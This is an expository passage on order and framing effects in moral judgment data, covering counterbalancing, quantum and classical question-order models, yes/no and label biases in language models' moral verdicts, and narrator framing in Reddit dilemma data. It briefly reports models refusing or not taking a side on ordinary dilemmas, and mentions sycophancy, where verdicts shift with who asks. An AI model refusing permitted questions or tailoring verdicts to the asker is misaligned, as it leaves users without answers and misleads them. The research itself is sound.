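Suppose half the respondents judge case A and then case B, and the other half judge them in reverse. Let a and b be the average verdicts on A and B when each comes first. Let t be a shift that affects whichever case comes second, perhaps because people are tired or have become stricter. Let k_A be the shift in the verdict on A caused by having judged B, and k_B the shift in the verdict on B caused by having judged A.

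| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | a | a + t + k_A |
| B | b | b + t + k_B |

Counterbalancing means using both orders equally often and averaging over them. The estimated gap between the cases is then

(a − b) + (k_A − k_B) / 2

Counterbalancing cancels the common shift t from the estimated gap between A and B, but it cancels carryover only if carryover shifts both judgments equally and in the same direction. If judging B first shifts the judgment of A, but judging A first doesn't shift the judgment of B, half of the shift in A stays in the estimate. If each judgment shifts towards the other, the carryover shifts k_A and k_B have opposite signs, so the estimated gap is too small even when the two shifts are equally large.

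Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected trolley ratings in which the gap between the switch and pushing cases was 2.3 points when each came first and 1.0 when each came second. Counterbalancing averages the two gaps to 1.65, and recruiting more people wouldn't bring that average closer to 2.3.

Using only first-position answers removes carryover bias, because nothing in the study precedes them. It also makes the estimate less precise. The researcher discards half of the answers and compares different people, so differences in how harshly people judge in general no longer cancel out. If people's verdicts on the two cases have a correlation of 0.5, this method needs four times as many people as counterbalancing for the same precision.

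The four averages also can't separate t from carryover, because t never appears without k_A or k_B. To separate them, a researcher could have a third group judge A after an unrelated case. (Conjoint studies usually just assume that there is no carryover.)

### Carryover in moral and legal judgments

Carryover can occur between two questions about a single case. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, asked people how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved, and varied which question came first. The order affected judgments of punishment but not judgments of wrongness. They argue that people judge wrongness mainly by what the agent intended, but also consider the outcome when judging punishment. Intention and outcome can conflict, as when a man overloads a shelf that he believes is safe and it falls on a colleague. On this account,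 the clearer question influences the more ambiguous one. A survey that always asked about wrongness first would misrepresent people's views on punishment, and researchers could not detect this from its data.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training. In one study, participants acted as judges and had to decide whether a patient could lawfully end his life in hospital so that surgeons could use his organs to save two people. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and depression in the other. In another study, participants acted as jurors in a case where shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one version, the crew drew lots to choose the victim. In the other, two senior sailors attacked a junior one in his sleep because they expected him to die soonest.

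| Decision | Case judged first | Case judged second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant the application (multiple sclerosis) | 62% | 39% |
| Grant the application (depression) | 21% | 9% |
| Convict (victim chosen by lot) | 37% | 48% |
| Convict (junior sailor attacked) | 71% | 82% |

The majority decision on multiple sclerosis flips. Counterbalancing puts approval at 50%, which suggests an even split that appeared in neither order.

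Troop and Lagnado describe the effects as asymmetric, mainly because of participants' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating of the multiple sclerosis application fell by 14.5 points when it came second, while that of the depression application fell by only 5.6, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the shipwreck study, judgments of the attack on the junior sailor were the ones that shifted, and they shifted away from the more acceptable case before it. This is hard to explain as an attempt to look consistent. Troop and Lagnado also warn that reversing the order of the cases doesn't always control for effects like these.

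However, a common shift t could explain the yes-or-no decisions more simply, without any carryover from the content of the earlier case. All four decisions became harsher when the case came second, and the odds of granting the application fell by about three-fifths for both illnesses, so most of the asymmetry disappears in log odds. The shift can't explain the trolley ratings, in which pushing scored slightly better when it came second, but the legal studies can't rule it out because they never put an unrelated case first.

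Jurors who read the lottery case first may also realise that the sailors in the attack case could have drawn lots. Their later verdict would then be better informed, and a value learner should prefer it. Troop and Lagnado tested this by telling jurors about the alternative directly. Of those who judged only the attack, 71% convicted, compared with 92% of those who judged the lottery case first. When a prosecutor pointed out that the crew could have drawn lots, 75% convicted. In a later study, the prosecutor told the story of a real whaling crew who drew lots. Of the jurors who heard it, 37% mentioned a fairer method, compared with 9% of those who didn't, but their conviction rate was only 5 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Information about the lottery therefore seems to explain little of the shift.

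The cause of the trolley effect is also unsettled. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) lists several competing explanations, including a wish to treat like cases alike, a response to new evidence, and the transfer of one case's causal structure to the next. Without an agreed explanation, nobody can predict k for an untested pair of cases.

### A model borrowed from quantum theory

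Some psychologists model order effects with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that quantum physics matters in the brain. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) presents a model in which answering a question changes the state that the next question measures, unless the state already guarantees the answer.

The simplest version fits on a sheet of paper:

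1. An arrow of length 1 (a vector) represents the person's state of mind.
2. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no". Different questions can have axes at different angles.
3. Dropping a perpendicular from the tip of the arrow to an axis gives the arrow's projection, which is like its shadow on that axis. The squared length of the projection is the probability of that answer. By Pythagoras' theorem, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1.
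4. Once the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer, stretched back to length 1. The next question starts from there.

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with a 1997 Gallup poll, which asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. In their drawing, the arrow is close to both "yes" axes, so the chance of "yes" to the first question is 70% if it is about Clinton and 96% if it is about Gore. The two "yes" axes are 45 degrees apart, so any answer about one man leaves the arrow 45 degrees from both of the other man's axes, and the chance of "yes" to the second question is 50%. The chance of "yes" to both questions is therefore 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 when Clinton comes first and 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 when Gore does. The effects were smaller in the real poll, where coming second raised Clinton's rating from 50% to 57% and lowered Gore's from 68% to 60%.

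If two projections commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result, the model predicts no order effect and the ordinary rules of probability apply. Projections onto axes at 45 degrees to each other don't commute. In the general model, the space can have any number of dimensions, and "yes" can correspond to a plane or something larger instead of a single axis.

### The QQ equality

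The model predicts, with no adjustable parameters, that the probability of giving matching answers (yes to both questions or no to both) is the same in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ (quantum question) equality.

To derive it, let A be the projection onto "yes" for the first question and B the projection onto "yes" for the other. The projections onto "no" are then 1 − A and 1 − B. Let ⟨X⟩ be the expectation of X, which is the dot product of the starting arrow with X applied to that arrow. Projecting twice onto the same axis gives the same result as projecting once, so AA = A and BB = B.

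When question A comes first,

P(yes, yes) = ⟨ABBA⟩ = ⟨ABA⟩

P(no, no) = ⟨(1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A)⟩ = ⟨1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA⟩

Adding these cancels ABA:

P(matching answers) = ⟨1 − A − B + AB + BA⟩

Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so the other order gives the same probability. The result holds for any starting arrow and any number of dimensions. It also holds for a group of people with different arrows if the researcher assigns the orders at random.

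Suppose that in one order 0.40 of people say yes to both questions and 0.30 say no to both, and that in the other order 0.55 say yes to both and 0.15 say no to both. Order matters, since each share changes by 0.15. But the share of people giving the same answer to both questions is 0.70 in both orders, so the equality holds. If 0.25 had said no to both in the second order, the total there would have been 0.80 and the equality would have failed. With 500 people in each order, that difference of 0.10 would be more than three standard errors.

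Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments of their own. The totals below come from their published response rates.

| Questions | People | Matching answers, one order | Matching answers, other order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton and Gore honest | 879 | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Gingrich and Dole honest | 814 | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Racial hostility (poll) | 945 | 82.1% | 80.2% |
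| Rose and Jackson eligible for the Hall of Fame | 968 | 65.8% | 81.0% |
| Racial hostility (laboratory) | 224 | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| Affirmative action (laboratory) | 224 | 79.7% | 84.0% |

The agreement in the first three polls is impressive. The laboratory results are weaker evidence, because with so few people a discrepancy of 7.6 points isn't statistically significant. Wang, Solloway and colleagues then tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments, and reported strong support for it in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014).

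The poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson clearly violates the equality. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model predicts this failure. The derivation requires that only the earlier answer changes the respondent's state between questions, but interviewers also gave new information by explaining each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. Most moral studies break the same condition, because people read a new story before each judgment. To test the equality on the trolley cases, a researcher would have to describe both cases in full before asking either question.

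Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025) report in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* that some published data from outside opinion polling, on aesthetic perception, also violate the equality.

### Classical models that make the same prediction

Wang and colleagues challenged other researchers to explain the equality with ordinary probability. In response, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes a class of repeat-choice models. Some of these models predict the equality without adjustable parameters and fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model does.

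A simple model in this spirit shows why. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion on both questions, but a share r of people repeat their first answer when they reach the second question. Their answers then always match. Everyone else gives mismatched answers only if their opinions differ, so

P(mismatched answers) = (1 − r) × (share of people whose opinions differ)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order, so the QQ equality follows. The model also reproduces the worked example exactly if 40% of people favour "yes" on both questions, 45% favour "no" on A and "yes" on B, 15% favour "no" on both, and a third of each group repeat their first answer. When A comes first, a third of the 45% say "no" twice, so the probabilities are 0.40 for yes–yes and 0.30 for no–no. When B comes first, the same third say "yes" twice, so the probabilities are 0.55 for yes–yes and 0.15 for no–no. The model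 uses no vectors and assumes only that some people repeat their first answer without thinking hard about the second question.

*Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2017) proposes another classical alternative to the quantum model. In their model, people estimate probabilities by sampling from memory with random errors, and an earlier question affects what they sample. Costello and Watts argue that this model predicts other regularities in people's estimates that the quantum model can't explain.

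Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that essentially any data on sequences of answers fit some classical model in which answering can change the person's state. Order effects rule out only the classical models in which answering leaves the state undisturbed. Because models that let answering change the state can fit essentially any data, a good fit is no evidence for them. The quantum model predicted a regularity before anyone had looked for it, which counts in its favor. But simple classical models predict the same regularity, so the surveys don't show that judgment follows quantum rules.

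### Reciprocity and repeated answers

The version of the quantum model with one axis per answer makes the stronger prediction that the probability of moving from one axis to another is the same in both directions, because it depends only on the angle between them. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derive the Grand Reciprocity equations from this and find that most of the available data sets violate them.

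In the Clinton and Gore poll, for example, 92% of the people who had just called Clinton honest then said the same of Gore, while 74% of those who had just called Gore honest then said the same of Clinton. If each answer were a single axis, the two figures should be equal. The simple drawing therefore doesn't fit the poll it is used to illustrate, and the model has to represent answers as larger subspaces. Wang and Busemeyer always allowed for these, and the QQ equality still applies to them. But larger subspaces leave more freedom to fit the data, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call for further tests of this version of the model.

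Repeated questions cause a more basic problem. People who answer A, then B, then A again usually give the same answer to A both times. In the 45-degree example, however, answering the question about Gore leaves a 50% chance of "yes" about Clinton, whatever the person said before, so half of the people would contradict their earlier answer. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argued in 2014 that the standard model can't produce order effects between two questions if people also repeat their answers reliably.

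Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, showed that a more general quantum theory of measurement can combine the two. In their solution, the projections for the two questions commute, but answering a question changes the state in some way other than projection. Their example proves this is possible but doesn't describe real respondents, because everyone in it gives opposite answers to the two questions.

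Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, acknowledge that the projection rule can't account for both order effects and memory of earlier answers, and compare three more general models. But Fuyama and colleagues point out that the more general measurements can either satisfy or violate the QQ equality. A model that allows for memory therefore no longer predicts the equality, and that prediction was the best evidence for the original model.

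### Recovering an order-free verdict

Little of the evidence for the QQ equality concerns moral verdicts on cases. Of the six data sets in the table, two ask whether politicians are honest and two ask how common racial hostility is. The questions about affirmative action and the Hall of Fame come closest to asking what ought to be done, and the Hall of Fame poll is the one that violates the equality. The equality applies to yes-or-no answers, while many moral studies collect ratings. The evidence that order affects moral verdicts is much stronger than the evidence for any of these models of why it does.

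*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* concludes that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away". The models differ on this, and the worked example shows how:

- **Additive carryover.** Each case has a verdict that the earlier judgment shifts. The first-position averages estimate it directly, and the researcher can also use the second-position answers after subtracting the estimated shift for that pair.
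- **Repeating the first answer.** Everyone has an opinion on both questions, and the data reveal how many people hide it. First-position approval is 40% for A and 85% for B. Approval of A rises by 15 points when it comes second, and dividing this by the 45-point gap gives the share who repeat, one third. The researcher can then work out that 40% of people favour "yes" on both questions.
- **Projections that don't commute.** First-position answers still describe the undisturbed state, one question at a time. But there is no order-free share of people who favour "yes" on both. It is 40% in one order and 55% in the other, and neither figure is a distorted version of a third.

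All three models therefore imply that a learner that needs only a separate verdict on each case should use the answers people give when that case comes first. The models' disagreement matters if the learner must predict how verdicts on different cases are related, such as whether the people who would divert the trolley would also push the man. None of the models settles whether a first reaction is the verdict worth learning, since comparing cases can help people notice something relevant.

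First-position answers also require many more participants. Getting 200 of them for each of 20 cases takes 4,000 people, whereas 200 people could each judge all 20. If those 200 people see the cases in random orders, each case comes first for only about ten of them. Each of the 380 ordered pairs of cases would also occur back to back only about ten times, which is too few to estimate every carryover separately. A researcher could treat the carryovers as random draws, as in the mixed-effects models for wordings, and estimate how much they vary. This would give a more realistic margin of error for the average verdicts, but it wouldn't remove the average shift caused by judging other cases first. Estimating that shift requires enough first-position answers to compare with the rest.

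## Separating a language model's moral stance from the form of its answer

Language models both learn from moral verdicts and supply them, for instance when a developer has one model judge another's answers. Any effect of the answer format on those verdicts then enters the training data. If the judging model tends to say "no", acts will look better when the question is "Is this wrong?" than when it is "Is this acceptable?".

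### A tendency to say "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to realistic moral dilemmas with those of several language models. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice could depend on which option the question named. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", advising the person to stay in the first case and leave in the second. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, this yes–no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models tested (GPT-4-turbo,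 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1).

The bias seems to come from training models to be chatbots. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but the version without that training did not. Neither did a third version, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models. Human raters could miss the bias because a rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

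Labels can have a similar effect. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave language models written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's decisions. In Takemoto's data, some kinds of character also appeared more often under one label than the other, so a model biased toward one label could appear to have a moral preference. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several attributes and seemed to choose at random.

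### What a flipped question can't show

Suppose a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve of this act? Answer yes or no" and "Do you oppose this act? Answer yes or no". It may be drawn to the word "no", to whichever option comes second, or to turning down whatever the question proposes. All three explanations predict the same pair of answers. They come apart only when the researcher changes the printed order or replaces the words with arbitrary letters:

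| What attracts the model | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" | Letters instead of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "no" | No to both | No to both | No pull |
| The second option | No to both | Yes to both | The letter that comes second |
| Turning down the proposal | No to both | No to both | The letter that means "no" |

The same problem affects measurements of omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction over harm from action. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could end an injured deer's suffering by killing it. The question in the first version is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?". In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?". Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, because the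 model chooses inaction both times. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But because "no" means inaction in both versions, a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction. Adding the question "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help to separate the two biases, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

### Stance and pull in one pair of questions

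Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, developed a set of tests that separates these influences. It starts from a pair of mirrored questions about one act. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the act when favouring it means saying "yes", and p₋ the share that favour it when favouring it means saying "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always in favour). b measures the pull of the answer form, and a negative value means a pull towards "no".

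Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes the act. Then z = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = +0.10, a slight leaning in favour, and b = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, a strong tendency to answer "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model is against the act, and one who asked only the second, that it is firmly in favour.

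The estimate of stance relies on the pull being equally strong in both questions, which is the sum-to-zero constraint again. The pair of answers can't test this assumption. Even an equal pull can distort z. Suppose a model would favour an act 90% of the time without any pull, which gives z = 0.80. If the pull shifts the log odds by 2, up in one question and down in the other, the shares become 98.5% and 55%, and z falls to about 0.53. The sign of z is still right, but z understates the strength of the stance.

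### Crossing polarity, order and label

Huang next varied the printed order. Averaging b over "yes or no" and "no or yes" gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position. With reasoning turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a word effect of −0.40 and a position effect of −0.33, so it favored "no" and whichever option came second. The two effects add up when "yes" comes first, giving b = −0.74. They almost cancel when "no" comes first, leaving b at about −0.07, so a test using only that order would have suggested that the model had hardly any bias.

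This "word" pull still includes any tendency to accept or reject the proposal, since "yes" always accepts it. To separate the word from the acceptance, Huang told the model to answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Each question has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, covering every combination of the verb (approve or oppose), the letter that means "yes" and the printed order. A model that only favors the letter B, or the second option, will accept in half of the versions and reject in the other half, so an excess of affirmative answers across all eight shows a preference for affirming, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

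The 20 dilemmas are based on those of Cheung and colleagues, and many of them describe historical events. Huang put them to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much reasoning the researcher requests before the answer. This took 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet because several models refused to answer them. These are some of the results:

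| Configuration | b with "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirming (letters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

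The two Claude 4.5 models have the largest biases, which come almost entirely from words and positions. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain because only 43% of the planned question sets were completed with usable answers. GPT-5.6 Luna looks nearly unbiased on yes/no questions, but about 71% of its answers were affirmative when it had to reply with letters. The pattern recurred with numerals, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, and the phrases "I do" and "I do not". After correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one pull larger than 0.05.

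Huang describes Luna's preference for affirming as hidden, which assumes that it also operates in ordinary yes/no questions but that something offsets it there. The unfamiliar answer format might instead create the preference. Letters can also introduce biases of their own. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, for example, had a pull of 0.32 towards one of the two letters.

The preference also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Changing "approve" to "oppose" alters only one word, but someone who is neutral can coherently say "no" to both versions. Huang therefore repeated the tests on three configurations with fully rewritten questions, each proposing one of the two courses of action. Luna's preference for affirming fell from about +0.4 to between +0.07 and +0.13, with margins of error that include zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in its yes/no answers. In the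 two Claude 4.5 models, the pull towards "no" grew stronger. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one kind of question, and a learner shouldn't subtract it from answers to another.

Neutrality doesn't explain the large word pulls. Sonnet 4.5's pull shrank when letters replaced the words, although a neutral respondent would have turned down both proposals in either format. The models also almost always took a side when they answered in their own words.

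### Telling robustness from saturation

A small b can mean that the answer form has little influence on a model, or that the model's stance on the test cases is so strong that a modest influence couldn't change its answers. Telling these apart requires a measure of stance that doesn't come from the yes/no answers. Huang asked each model to rate on numerical scales how acceptable, right or advisable each course of action was. The question had 24 versions, which differed in the length and direction of the scale, among other things. The average is a score θ between −1 and +1.

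The form of the question also affects the scale. For a given dilemma, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, and in the median configuration about 90% of that variation came from the question's form and the rest from random differences between repeats. The variation was small compared with the spread between dilemmas, and the generalizability coefficients were 0.79 to 0.97.

Huang then fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

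p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

The susceptibility m is the size of the pull, in the same units as the stance. The parameter s describes how sharply the answers change with the stance, and a small s means the model is decisive.

If a model has m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, then on a dilemma where it has no leaning (θ = 0), p₊ is 27% and p₋ is 73%, so b = −0.46. On a dilemma where it clearly favours the act (θ = 0.8), p₊ is 95% and p₋ is 99%, so b = −0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test made up of easy dilemmas would miss this susceptibility. The same effect of scale makes framing shift more human verdicts when opinion is evenly divided.

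Three configurations with small biases turned out to differ in this respect:

- **GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning** was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any pull should show clearly, yet its estimated word susceptibility was only −0.03. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, so some susceptibility remains possible. And this robustness is limited to yes/no answers, given the preference for affirming that appeared with letters.
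- **Gemini 3 Flash** was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests large pulls towards "no" and towards the first option, which its clear views mostly concealed.
- **Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning** was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data say little about its susceptibility.

If m and s are properties of the model rather than the test cases, they should predict the pull on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before decoding the yes/no answers. The average word pull was −0.49 (predicted −0.44), and the average position pull was −0.32 (predicted −0.37). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas worked better than the fitted curve. A learner that needs a verdict on a particular case should therefore ask about that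 case in several forms rather than rely on subtracting a predicted pull, since asking again takes little effort with a language model.

### Uneven effects of reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers reduces some pulls but not others. With "yes" first, b went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position pull (−0.13 to −0.02), but the word pull persisted. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning, but its bias was +0.19 with low reasoning effort and +0.11 with high effort.

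Luna's results show why a single flipped question is a poor way to monitor progress. Its b stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of effort, while its preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. An evaluator who looked only at b would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of questions, and when Huang gave it a budget of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), it used a median of seven. Comparisons between "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" conditions can therefore be misleading unless researchers report how much reasoning the model did.

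### Refusals and changes over time

Some answers express no moral view. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave GPT-4o the prompt "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and got "yes" 14% of the time. When the question was changed to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", GPT-4o said "yes" 99% of the time. The two questions differ, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do, but GPT-4o also said "yes" every time when the prompt kept "Should I" and described the dilemma in full. On the original prompt, 69% of its responses were refusals or took no clear side and 17% were "no", so a learner that treated everything except "yes" as disapproval would badly misjudge the model's stance.

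A "yes" can be just as uninformative. GPT-4o mini approved of pushing the man off the footbridge in 92% of its answers when asked whether it was permissible, and in at most 7% when asked whether the user should do it. This gap could reflect a real distinction between permission and advice, but the model also said "yes" to every version of the lever question, including one in which Himmelreich had reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

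The pulls can also change while the model's name stays the same. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to an identical prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers to a small set of matched questions in June and August 2026. A measure of its preference for one position fell by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, while b stayed at −0.27. A correction estimated in June could therefore be out of date by August for one kind of pull and still accurate for another.

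Huang's main results come from answers that models gave between 27 June and 21 August 2026. Developers have since released successors to several of these models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The pulls may differ in size in the successors, since the pulls Huang measured showed no consistent trend with a model's age or size. Cheung and colleagues studied even older models.

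### Answers in the model's own words

The most direct way to avoid a pull towards an answer word is to supply no answer words. Huang asked models in 21 of the configurations to state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models, from different families, record which course each answer chose. Both recorded a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses, and in those they never recorded opposite choices. Their records differed only on whether a response had committed to a choice, and Huang recommends passing such cases to a person instead of forcing a verdict.

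The two recorders agreed, which shows only that they could read the answers reliably. To test whether the answers reflect a stable stance, Huang compared the free-text answers with θ across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the free-text answers agreed equally well with z from the yes/no questions. Three quite different ways of answering put the dilemmas in much the same order. This is good evidence that these models have a stance on each dilemma that doesn't depend on the answer format, and that a learner can recover it by balancing the forms or by using free text.

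The evidence is better for rankings than for thresholds, because a correlation ignores any shift that applies to every act. Even with a correlation of 0.87, about a quarter of the variation between dilemmas is not shared.

Huang also used the same stories for all three measures, varying the question and the answer format but never the wording of the stories. Any effect of how a story is told would therefore appear in all three, and a learner would mistake it for part of the model's stance.

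## The narrator's framing in everyday moral judgment data

The researchers who wrote the trolley cases and kidney comparisons had no stake in the verdicts. Much larger collections of moral judgments come from people who describe their own conflicts online and ask strangers who was in the wrong. These cases are realistic, but readers usually get only one account of each event, from someone involved in it.

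### How a post gets its verdict

Most of this data comes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. A narrator posts a question such as "AITA [Am I the asshole] for not paying for my brother's graduate school?", followed by the story. Readers reply with one of five labels: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. After 18 hours, a bot takes the label in the highest-scoring comment as the final verdict, according to *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024).

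The final verdict doesn't show how divided the readers were. The dataset for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps some of this information by giving each of its 22,451 posts a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). The comments are also not independent judgments, because readers see and vote on each other's comments.

Other collections are larger, such as the one used in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which has 102,998 posts and over 7 million comments with verdicts. Of the 1.26 million comments counted in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), 57% blamed only the other party and 30% blamed only the narrator. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) took about 30,000 post titles as situations and ignored the verdicts.

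### What the narrator controls

The narrator's character and conduct help cause the event. They also shape the account of it, because the narrator decides where the story starts, which facts to include and how to describe the other person's motives. An inconsiderate person is more likely to start a quarrel, and probably also more likely to leave out the other side's reasons. Readers see only the account, so the event can affect their verdict only through it.

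Suppose one narrator's conduct was a 6 on a ten-point scale of badness, and the framing makes it seem 3 points less bad. Another narrator's conduct was a 4, and the framing makes it seem 1 point less bad. Both now seem like a 3, so readers give them the same verdict.

One-sided narration is harmless for some purposes. A learner that sees the same text as the readers can learn how they weigh the stated facts, even if those facts are incomplete. Problems arise if readers silently correct for what they suspect the narrator left out, or if the finished system has to judge events that a neutral party or the narrator's opponent describes. Readers' reactions to the narrator's tone are a problem regardless, because the learner may mistake them for views about conduct.

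### Why regression can't separate the telling from the event

For post i, the readers' average verdict can be written as

Y_i = C_i + T_i + e_i

where C_i is the contribution of the event's moral content, T_i the effect of the telling, and e_i noise. With one telling per event, n posts give n averages but 2n unknowns. In the invented survey with two framings, one convention was enough to fix the zero point for the whole study, but here the analyst would need a separate assumption for each post.

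Controlling for features of the event cannot separate the effect of a narrator's framing from the effect of their conduct, because every available measure of that conduct comes from the narrator's own post. Suppose readers blame 45% of narrators who insist that they did nothing wrong and 30% of the rest (invented figures). The insistence may annoy readers, or people who behaved badly may be more likely to insist. To distinguish these explanations, a regression would have to compare narrators whose conduct was equally bad. Controlling for the available measures compares narrators who *describe* equally bad conduct, so the source of the 15-point gap stays unknown.

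A second telling of the same event helps, because C_i cancels when the two verdicts are subtracted. What the difference measures depends on where the second telling comes from:

- **Several witnesses.** Their accounts differ in both wording and choice of facts, so the difference in verdicts includes both.
- **The other party.** This account probably leans the opposite way. Averaging the two verdicts removes the slant only if the slants are equally strong.
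- **A controlled rewrite.** The researcher changes the wording and keeps the narrator's facts. This isolates the effect of wording, but anything the narrator left out is still missing.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes written for the study, each with one set of facts and an account from each party. The model always sees both accounts, so if its verdict depends on which party is asking, a detail missing from one account can't be the reason.

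### Rewriting 2,939 posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce eleven controlled rewrites of each of 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive remark. Four other models then gave 129,156 judgments of these versions.

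The researchers compared each judgment with the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. They counted any change among the five labels as a flip, even one from "everyone is at fault" to "the narrator is at fault". The last column below is the share of original posts on which the three runs did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Self-disagreement |
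| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

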